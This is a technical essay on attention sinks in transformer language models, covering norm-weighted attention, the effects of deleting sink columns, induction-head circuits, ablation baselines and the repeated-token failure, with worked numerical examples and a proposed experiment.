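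The separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. If they had been collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, they should have attended broadly to the passage. Clark and colleagues also calculated how sensitive BERT's loss was to each attention weight, and found that small changes in the weights on the separator had very little effect from layer 5 onwards. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

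In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) wrote a head's output as a sum of terms A(i, j)·f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. If f(xⱼ) is very short, the weight A(i, j) hardly affects the output. They therefore measured a token's contribution by the length of the whole term, A(i, j)·‖f(xⱼ)‖, which is called norm-weighted attention.

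In BERT, norm-weighted attention to the separator was small even where the plain weight was large. Larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the attention weights showed almost no such trend. Reading the weights alone would therefore miss one way BERT reduces the contribution of common words.

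A translation test gives better evidence that the norms improve the reading, because it has a correct answer. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model and used its attention to guess which German word matched each English word. They compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with plain weights and 25.0 with norm-weighted attention, averaged over five training runs. One reason for the difference was that the token marking the end of the German sentence drew heavy attention but had a short vector.

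The improvement is moderate, and norms don't show what a head's output is used for. The lower errors came from matching each German word to the English word the model had just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched it to the word the model was about to write, the layer with the largest norms had an error rate of 83.0, because the large amount of information it moved concerned a different word.

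The first token of Llama models shows the same offset, but it can depend on the input. *Unveiling and Controlling Anomalous Attention Distribution in Transformers* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B the offset begins in the first layer when the text starts with the model's usual start token, but in the third layer when it starts with a different token. In a large BERT, replacing the special tokens at the two ends of the text made the value vectors there longer. Researchers should therefore measure value-vector lengths on the input they are studying, since a token with a very short value vector in one setting may have a longer one in another.

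The following example shows how much the picture can change. Suppose a head attends to three tokens.

| Token | Weight | Vector length | Contribution | Share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 20% |
| Second token | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | 71% |
| Third token | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 9% |

The first token receives 90% of the attention but accounts for only a fifth of the summed lengths. Most of the head's output comes from a token that would look almost blank in a plot of the attention weights.

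### What the norms leave out

Lengths don't include direction, so they can't show when two contributions cancel. If the first token's vector pointed directly against the second's, their sum would have length 0.115, compared with 0.16 for the second token's vector alone. The sink would then be removing more than a quarter of the second token's contribution rather than adding a fifth of the output.

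Some cancellation of this kind seems to occur in real models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens had a median cosine with one another of about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral and about 0.4 in Gemma, but slightly negative cosines with the sink's value vector. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found a similar opposition and tested it by setting the sink's value vector to zero. In heads with small outputs, the output then turned towards the direction that content words share. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information, contrary to the view that a short value vector makes them inert.

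With "slightly negative" cosines, this cancellation is weak in a busy head and stronger in a dormant one. At a cosine of −0.1, the sink in the table would cancel only about 3% of the second token's contribution. If the head instead gives 0.99 of its attention to the sink and 0.008 to the second token, the sink's term has a length of about 0.05 and the second token's term has a length of 0.016, so the same cosine cancels about 31% of the second token's term. Both terms are tiny, however, and whether the difference matters depends on how later layers respond to the second token's direction.

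Shares can mislead because they hide how small the lengths are. In the same example, if the third token gets the remaining 0.002, the lengths add up to only 0.07, while in an active head they could easily exceed 1. The sink supplies 73% of that 0.07, so a plot of shares makes it look like the head's main source. A plot of norm-weighted attention should therefore keep the absolute lengths or show the length of the head's total output beside the shares.

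### Deleting the sink and rescaling

A simpler way to clean up an attention pattern is to delete the sink's column and divide the remaining weights by their total so they sum to one again. This can make a dormant head look active. In the table below, a dormant head and an active head both attend to the same word.

| | Dormant head | Active head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.99 | 0.10 |
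| Weight on the word | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| Weight on all other tokens | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Word's weight after deletion and rescaling | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Word's contribution, if its vector has length 2 | 0.016 | 1.44 |

After rescaling, both heads appear to give the word 80% of their attention, although the word contributes 90 times as much to the active head's output. To see what the rescaling discards, let s be the weight on the sink. The head's output is then

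output = s·f(sink) + (1 − s)·(average of the other tokens' vectors, using the rescaled weights)

Rescaling the non-sink weights to sum to 1 keeps the weighted average of those tokens' values but drops the factor 1 − s, where s is the sink's share of attention. That factor sets how strongly the head writes the average to its output. The ranking of the remaining tokens doesn't change, because every weight grows by the same factor. This is probably why Clark and colleagues found that ignoring special tokens when picking each word's most-attended partner hardly changed the accuracy of most heads. They checked only the top-ranked word, and only for words where the head's function applied. A ranking can't show whether the head was doing anything at the other words.

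The problem gets worse when averaging over heads. Suppose a layer has the active head from the table and nine dormant heads, each with 0.99 on the sink and only 0.0005 on the word. Rescaling each head before averaging gives the word 0.125 of the attention, because every dormant head counts as much as the active one. Adding up the raw weights of all ten heads and then rescaling once gives the word 0.73. Deleting the sink column without rescaling also avoids the error, since the dormant heads' remaining weights stay close to zero.

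To save memory, a model can store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports Xiao and colleagues' finding that perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are dropped, and that keeping just four of them brings it back down. Removing a key from a softmax is the same as deleting its column and rescaling the rest, so without those tokens the model itself has to use rescaled weights. In the dormant head above, the word's contribution would rise from 0.016 to 1.6. The jump in perplexity is consistent with many heads suddenly writing vectors that had been close to zero, though losing any constant term from the sink could also contribute.

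### Sink weight as a measure of whether a head is on

If the sink's value vector is short, the factor 1 − s by itself indicates how active the head is at a given position.

Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. Among the value vectors they plotted, BOS has the smallest norm and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise. They compare the head to an if-else statement and call it a real example of the Bigram-Backcopy task. Ran-Milo bases his trigger task on this head and on a head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code.

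Deleting BOS from this head's pattern would remove the "else" half of its behaviour. On text without apostrophes, the rescaled pattern would still show the head attending to something at every position, and a researcher might try to explain those weights. They probably mean little, since training puts little pressure on weights that contribute almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues add that the head's two modes are sharp only on inputs like those it was trained on, because attention spreads out as the context grows. In a very long text, BOS may therefore get less weight because the head can no longer concentrate its attention, rather than because it has found its trigger.

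Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that help control this switch. In the median head of the GPT-2 medium model they studied, the average output vector for other tokens is 19.4 times as long as the one for BOS. At that ratio, if the other tokens' vectors are of average length, BOS needs about 95% of the attention for its term to be as long as all the others' combined.

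To find the neurons, they looked for MLP neurons that push a head's query towards the key of BOS. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of its output vector w to the residual stream. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the head's score for BOS then changes in proportion to

h = (W_q·w)·k_BOS

where W_q is the head's query matrix, k_BOS is the key of BOS, and w has length 1. A positive h suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative h suggests that it turns the head up.

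The score is only a prediction, because a neuron could raise the attention scores of other tokens by just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested it by removing a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used tokens from the second half of each text, because short contexts can distort the attention on BOS. When they removed neuron 3594 of layer 4 from the input of head 0 in layer 5, the head attended less to BOS and the norm of its output increased. They call it an attention-deactivation neuron because it suppresses the head's output, and they show five more neurons that suppress or activate heads.

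This is good evidence that earlier layers adjust the weight on BOS and that the adjustment changes how much a head writes. It doesn't show how much of the model's sink behaviour depends on such neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues picked the examples for their high scores. The result still means that a change in sink weight from one position to the next can be worth explaining. A circuit description that starts from rescaled patterns would leave out neuron 3594, because the neuron mainly affects the BOS column, which the researcher deleted.

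Sink weights may also help detect false statements by a model. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* calculates sink scores from attention patterns and trains a classifier on them to identify such statements. The classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, even though the scores themselves contain no information about the values. This suggests that much of the signal comes from sinks that contribute to the attention output. Deleting the sinks before the analysis would have removed this signal. However, sinks may predict false statements without causing them.

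### A translation model with the sinks filtered out

*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) argues for filtering. It studies cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. Cross-attention runs from the translation being written to the words of the source sentence, and researchers often use it to work out which words correspond.

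When the model translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, between 83% and 91% of its cross-attention went to punctuation, language tags and other special tokens, mostly the token that marks the end of the sentence. The share was 80% to 83% for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. Mutisya and Mugane's filter sets the weights on all these tokens to zero and rescales the rest. They apply it separately to each head, layer and step before averaging, so dormant heads count as much as active ones.

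They report the following scores before and after filtering. The first row is for a model given the correct translation up to each word, and the second is for a model that continues from its own output.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Given the correct translation so far | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Continuing from its own output | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 8.0 | 16.9 |

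Mutisya and Mugane conclude that unfiltered attention understates "content-level similarity" by nearly half and hides a real difference between the two modes. But their similarity score is the cosine between the average attention pattern and an even one, so it measures how widely attention is spread. Removing one dominant token will usually raise it. If the end-of-sentence token gets 0.83 of the attention and 21 other tokens share the rest equally, the score is about 26% before filtering and 100% afterwards, regardless of whether the model matched any words correctly.

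The gap also widened mostly because the scores are larger. Relative to the first row, the gap was 22% before filtering and 24% after. Mutisya and Mugane interpret the gap as more diffuse attention when the model continues from its own output, but by their definition the lower score means more concentrated attention.

Other figures in the study conflict. Language tags receive about 2% of the attention in the table of results but 40% to 45% in the discussion. The study also reports entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits for the filtered patterns. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and it can't exceed 4.5 bits over 22 tokens, which is about the average length of the source sentences. The comparison between languages relies partly on those entropies, so it is doubtful.

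The study shows that sinks dominate cross-attention in this model, so any average of the raw weights will mostly reflect attention to the end-of-sentence token. It does not show that filtering produces better alignments, because Mutisya and Mugane did not compare the filtered patterns with alignments made by people. Norm-weighted attention has passed such a test, though by a modest margin, in the smaller model of Kobayashi and colleagues. Mutisya and Mugane sensibly advise publishing raw and filtered figures side by side, and the length of each head's output vector would be a useful third figure.

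### Sinks that carry content

A sink's position limits what its value vector can contain. BOS has the same value vector in every text, so that vector can't carry information about the words that follow. A sink later in the text can attend to earlier words, so its value vector could carry information about them.

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a use for these later sinks, called "catch, tag, release". The sink catches the attention of a group of tokens. The head then copies the sink's value vector to all of them as a common tag, which later layers can use to tell the group apart from other tokens.

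In one small task, a model must average the numbers that come after a separator. For the sequence 7, 3, separator, 4, 8, the answer is 6. A two-layer attention model can provably do this by using the separator as a sink that tags the numbers after it. Each token has one entry for its number and one for its tag. In the first layer, 4 and 8 attend almost entirely to the separator, which writes a very large value into their tag entries. The numbers 7 and 3 come before the separator, so they can't attend to it and stay untagged. The separator's own tag cancels out. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tokens with a large tag, 4 and 8, and averages their numbers.

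The separator in this model receives nearly all the attention from later tokens, as BOS does in Bigram-Backcopy, but its value vector has a very large norm. Norm-weighted attention would distinguish the two cases. Deleting the separator from the first layer's attention pattern would hide the step the whole calculation depends on.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model gives the right answer with a particular set of weights. They describe the theorem as showing that averaging makes the mechanism necessary, but it leaves open whether other weights would work without a sink.

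In one head of layer 3 in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, some later tokens attended to one sink and the rest to another. The head's outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This suggests that later layers use the groups, but the groups could also persist in the residual stream unused.

Zhang and colleagues also compressed Phi-3 Medium to half its weights in three ways. The compressed model that kept its sinks improved more than the other two when the prompt included worked examples, as one would expect if tags help to separate the examples. But the compression methods may differ in other ways that affect accuracy, so the sinks may not be the reason.

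A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that the tags contain information such as whether a statement is true. The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tagging explains only the sinks that depend on the text, and that the earlier accounts, in which a sink supplies a constant term or switches a head off, are right about the first token. This division fits the causal mask, which prevents BOS from carrying information about later tokens. Under this division, deleting only the first column may leave other sinks in the pattern, and deleting every heavily attended token may remove content.

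Sinks other than BOS, called secondary sinks, are common. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examined 11 model families and found that these sinks draw less attention than BOS and last for varying numbers of layers. A token can therefore be a sink in some layers and an ordinary token in others, so a fixed list of tokens to delete won't work for every layer.

Lower performance after an edit to a sink does not by itself show that the sink holds content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied two models that process video and sound as well as text. Zeroing the largest dimensions of the sink tokens' keys reduced performance on two benchmarks, which the paper takes as evidence that the keys carry meaningful information. But zeroing even the single largest dimension also greatly reduced attention to the sinks, so performance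 could have dropped simply because heads could no longer use the sinks to switch off.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied ten models that read images, some of which form sinks on patches of the image. In the layer where these sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in the same direction as the text sink's.

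In four models, removing the image sinks left the output essentially unchanged. The attention they had held went mainly to the text sink, while attention to the part of the image that the question was about stayed the same. The patterns also became easier to read. Before the removal, the most-attended patch was never in the relevant part of the image, but afterwards it was for 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. In these models, the image sinks were empty, as the first position holds, and removing them did not make ordinary patches look more important than they were.

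In Gemma-4, by contrast, removing the image sinks changed the model's output and did not make the attention pattern clearer, so the sinks were supplying something the model used. The attention patterns alone would not have shown this, so a researcher should check the effect on the output before assuming that a sink contributes nothing.

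## Which parts of a toy circuit description survive in a large model

The induction head is a good test of how much of a toy circuit description carries over to a large model. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, and heads that behave the same way occur in models with billions of parameters.

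The toy description involves two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Mrs" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head builds its keys from that record. Its score is roughly

s(i, j) ≈ x(i)ᵀ · W · x(j − 1)

where x(i) is the embedding of token i, and W combines weights from both heads and gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. At the second "Mrs", the head therefore attends to "Potter", and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to.

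Elhage and colleagues also say that when the current token has no earlier copy, the head attends to the first token, which in their models is a special start token, and does nothing. But the formula doesn't produce this behaviour. At position 1, the previous-token head can attend only to the start token itself, so the formula compares the current token with the start token, and the two don't match. The start token's high score must come from another term, which the toy mechanism leaves out.

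### While the head is active

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They could not work out the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's probability (copying). This definition covers only positions where the current token has occurred before, so if a 100-token sequence without repeats occurs twice, it does not specify what the head does at the first 100 positions.

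When a large model has a counterpart to the toy circuit, prefix matching seems to carry over better than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues show three attention heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that also do more abstract work.

| What the head also does | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats whole sentences | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Matches words between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
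| Finds earlier lines with the same template | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the right place in the text, but it doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. They chose these heads as examples, so the behaviors in the table may not be typical of induction heads.

The connections between heads can differ too. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position vector of the previous "Mrs" into the current position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to find "Potter". This changes the query, whereas the original mechanism changes the keys. A researcher who checked only the behaviour would not notice the difference.

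The evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning is also weaker in large models. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They have no such ablations for their full-scale models and describe the evidence there as mainly correlational.

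### The resting state as a threshold

If an induction head attends to the start token when nothing matches, a matching token needs a higher attention score before the head copies from it. Suppose the head can see the start token and 1,000 ordinary tokens, and each ordinary token scores 0 unless it matches. To receive 95% of the attention when nothing matches, the start token needs a score of about 9.85. An exact match then needs about 12.85 to receive 95% itself.

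The difference is larger for partial matches. A related word with a score of 8 would get 13% of this head's attention, but 75% if the start token's score were also 0. If the description left out the resting state, readers would therefore expect the head to copy after weak matches, when it mostly stays inactive. This is an inference from the softmax formula, but it should matter in large models, where induction heads appear to match similar as well as identical tokens.

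In the toy model, a strong match can switch the head on by outscoring the start token (BOS), whose score acts as the threshold. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found MLP neurons that raise or lower a head's attention to BOS, so a large model can also move the threshold according to context. Their examples don't show that these neurons control induction heads in particular.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) document a circuit that uses a sink as a threshold. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

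Some of these models have a learned sink term in each head, like the sink logit in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Gao and colleagues report that this term made the attention circuits cleaner without much effect on the loss. One such model has to predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query and becomes active only if its scores exceed the sink.

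The following calculation shows why the sink matters here. If each of n tokens has the same score x and the sink has a logit of b, the share of attention that goes to tokens is

n·eˣ / (n·eˣ + e^b)

With 100 tokens and b = 10, this share is about 3% for x = 2 and 93% for x = 8. Without the sink, it would be 100% in both cases. The sink term therefore lets the head respond to the overall size of its scores.

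Another of their circuits, from a model without sink terms, closes a string with the matching single or double quotation mark. Its head uses one signal to find the opening quotation mark and another to copy the mark's type. The second signal is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. If it is near zero at all other tokens, the head can attend to them and still write almost nothing. An induction head can't do this because it may have to copy almost any token, so almost every token needs an informative value vector. Whether a toy circuit needs a sink therefore depends on both what its head copies and how often the head is idle.

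### What an ablation removes

To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. With massive activations, replacing them with zero gives very different results from replacing them with their mean, and the same problem arises on a smaller scale within circuits. In the quotation-mark circuit, the head's query is nearly the same at every token. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much, mostly because the head lost that constant rather than information about the text.

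A resting head in a large model could give a similarly misleading result. If its sink supplies a constant, implicit attention bias, zeroing the head's output removes that bias at every position. The loss may then rise even on text where the head copies nothing, and a researcher could mistake the head for part of the copying circuit. Replacing the output with its mean would avoid this error. This is an inference, since nobody has yet shown it for an induction head.

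The mean is a poor baseline if it combines the first token with the others. Suppose one dimension of the residual stream is 2,500 at the first token and 0.2 elsewhere. Over 64 tokens its mean is about 39, which is far too small for the first token and far too large for the rest. It is therefore better to compute separate means for sink tokens and ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues use one mean for all positions. This may do little harm in their models, because they ablate values after normalisation and some of the models have a separate sink term.

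Activation patching, in which a researcher runs two similar prompts and moves activations from one run into the other, has a different limitation. Gao and colleagues point out that it misses any part of a circuit whose activations are the same in both prompts. In one of their tasks, each pair of prompts uses the same variable name, so patching misses the part that copies the name. If both prompts begin with BOS, every activation at BOS is also identical, and patching it changes nothing. The sink would then seem irrelevant even if the head could not stay inactive without it.

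### Weights and averages that a few tokens can dominate

Elhage and colleagues found the connection between the two induction heads with a composition score. They multiplied the weight matrices of an earlier and a later head, took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and divided it by the norms of the two matrices. A high score suggests that the later head reads what the earlier one writes.

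A strong sink could distort the composition score. Suppose a later head's QK matrix has 64 independent directions, with a strength of 20 in the direction it uses to find the sink and 1 in each of the others. The sink direction then accounts for 400 of the 463 units of squared norm, or 86%. The score would mostly reflect whether an earlier head writes in that direction, and a useful connection through the other 63 could be hard to see. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the key weights in GPT-2 are largest in the dimensions that produce the sink, but the effect on composition scores is an inference.

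Interpretations of single weights may transfer even less well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models. The dense models compared include Pythia-70m, which is small by current standards, so a lack of sparsity can prevent such interpretations even in a small model.

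The similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoids the problem of choosing texts, but it could miss a sink for another reason. It averages the agreement between two models over random inputs whose entries each follow a standard normal distribution. These inputs have no fixed first token, whereas real inputs often start with the same BOS vector. Two models could therefore agree closely on every text that starts with BOS and still receive a lower score. This is also an inference.

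The best-documented distortion is in vector length. Gu and colleagues measured unusual lengths at the first token of LLaMA3-8B, so an average over all positions may describe neither the first token nor the rest.

The same problem should affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions and often judge by squared error. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 entries, the first token has entries of 2,500 and −1,500, and 999 other tokens have entries that are all 0.2. The first token then accounts for about 98% of the total squared length. An autoencoder could rebuild only that vector, fail on all the others, and appear to explain about 98% of the data. Leaving out sink tokens, or first scaling every vector to the same length, would prevent this.

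Similarity scores between two models have the same weakness if they are calculated from raw activations. If both models have a very large vector at the first token, their agreement there can hide disagreement at other positions. This is also an inference, but it is easy to check by calculating the score with and without the sink tokens.

Kurtosis, a measure of sparsity, can respond mainly to outliers because it depends on fourth powers. Gao and colleagues use it to show that the residual stream becomes sparser as they remove weights. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3, but adding a single value of 1,000 to about 524,000 such values with a variance of 1 raises the kurtosis above 200,000. Kurtosis is therefore a risky way to compare a toy model with a large one that has massive activations, though this doesn't mean that outliers explain Gao and colleagues' result.

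### A failure that the toy description does not predict

Large models that receive a long run of one word often stop repeating it and write unrelated text, although the toy description predicts that repetition should be easy. In that description, an induction head at each "poem" in "poem poem poem" finds an earlier "poem", attends to the next token, which is also "poem", and copies it. More repetitions give the head more copies to find.

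*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the way models create sinks. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output from this layer is distinctive. Neurons in the second MLP layer respond to that output by adding very large values, which create the sink.

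A long run of one token produces almost the same mark. The repeated tokens have identical value vectors, so averaging them gives that same vector. Only the tokens before the run can make the result different, and their share of attention falls as the run grows. For example, if there are five earlier tokens and each has an attention score 5 higher than a repeated token's, they receive 88% of the attention after 100 repetitions, 43% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of repetitions grows, the vector of the last repeated token approaches the vector that token would have if it were the only one in the input.

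The model then treats the repeated tokens like first tokens. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in LLaMA-3-8B. When Yona and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero, the unusually large vectors shrank at both BOS and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that the large vectors in both places have the same cause.

It is less clear why this stops the model from repeating the word. A likely reason is that massive activations leave almost nothing of a token's identity after normalisation. An induction head that attends to one of the repeated tokens would then read a sink's value vector instead of the value for "poem". Yona and colleagues don't trace individual induction heads in this way, so the claim about induction heads is an inference.

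Gu and colleagues tested the extreme case, a text made up entirely of one repeated token. The sink score fell to 0% in the Mistral and LLaMA models but stayed at 62.28% in GPT2-XL, whose position vectors still mark the first token. If Yona and colleagues are right about the cause, GPT-2 should be less prone to this repeated-token failure.

Yona and colleagues also tested a repair. They recorded the value of one sink neuron at the second token, where it is normally inactive, and used that value at every later position. The first token kept its sink. The edited models no longer failed on the repeated prompts shown in the paper, and their scores on five standard tests changed little. In LLaMA-2-7B, the changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.97 points. Mistral-7B lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each of the five tests, which is small but may not be just noise.

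The repair records the wrong value if the second token already belongs to a run of repeated tokens that is acting as a sink. The explanation is also incomplete. Some words, such as "dust", did not create sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they appeared, and Yona and colleagues found this exact behaviour of the first attention layer only in LLaMA-2.

Adding "otherwise, attend to the first token" to the description would not be enough to predict the problem. The description would also have to include how the model recognises the first token, because that step fails.

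### Correct but incomplete, or misleading

One can argue that the toy description is correct but incomplete, because sinks add a resting state to the mechanism and leave the rest unchanged. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads and build them from a previous-token head, as the toy model does. Olsson and colleagues find that induction heads appear suddenly early in training in all their models with more than one layer.

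The weight-sparse models partly support this view. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse four-layer model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. But they had trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, so this doesn't show that toy models trained on their own would learn matching circuits.

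The case that toy descriptions mislead is strongest when researchers use them to predict behaviour on unusual inputs. The induction-head description makes the wrong prediction when one word is repeated many times, and nothing in the description indicates that the prediction is unreliable. It can also mislead researchers about how much of a head's behaviour it explains, because tests on repeated sequences leave out the positions where the head is inactive.

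The bracket circuit shows that a small model's description can carry over better to other models when it includes the threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that extra tokens would dilute the average that the depth signal depends on, so the model should start to close long nested lists incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction relied on both the averaging head and the head with the sink. The shared error suggests that the ordinary models use a similar mechanism, but doesn't prove it.

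The evidence suggests that the toy description of what an induction head does after it finds a match is correct but incomplete for large models, although the connections can differ, as they do in GPT-2. A description that omits the sink can wrongly predict when the head is active or how it behaves on unusual text.

Methods that trace attention in large models will have to deal with the same omission. Gao and colleagues cite work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that explains attention patterns by splitting the query-key score into contributions from separate features. For a head with a sink, explaining the score of the chosen token is only half the job, because

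log(A(i, j) / A(i, 1)) = s(i, j) − s(i, 1)

A head can start attending to token j because j's score rises or because the score of the first token, the attention sink, falls. A trace that covers only j's score would miss a neuron that works by lowering the sink's score.

### A test with matched toy models

To decide between the two positions, researchers could train toy models that differ only in how their attention heads can add almost nothing to the output. One version would have no start token, another a fixed start token, and a third a learned key bias whose value vector is zero. The small models of Olsson and colleagues, which have one to six layers with or without MLPs, are a practical starting point. They were trained on about 10 billion tokens with a context of 8,192 tokens, which is long enough for sinks to form.

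Each version would need several training runs, because two runs of the same model can learn different circuits. Researchers would first compare the heads at positions where an earlier copy exists. If the toy description is correct but incomplete, all three versions should share the same previous-token head, matching term and copying circuit, and differ only in the term that makes the head inactive when there is no earlier copy. If removing the start token instead changes which heads connect or how they find a match, a description of one version would describe the others poorly.

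The next step is to compare the toy models with a large model such as Llama 3.1-8B, on text with and without repeated sequences. Because the models' weights don't correspond, researchers have to compare them through interventions. They could lower the sink's attention score by the same amount in each model and measure how much more often the induction heads copy after a weak match. They could also repeat Fesser and colleagues' value-vector test at positions where the induction heads should be idle.

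The clearest test would be to prompt two versions of a toy model with one token repeated many times. A version with enough layers and an MLP that creates its sink as LLaMA-2's does should stop repeating the token after enough repetitions. A version with a key bias should continue, because its heads can stay inactive by attending to the bias, without identifying the first token. If the key-bias version also fails, the sink explanation is incomplete. If it continues, training a larger model with the same key bias would show whether the prediction holds at scale.
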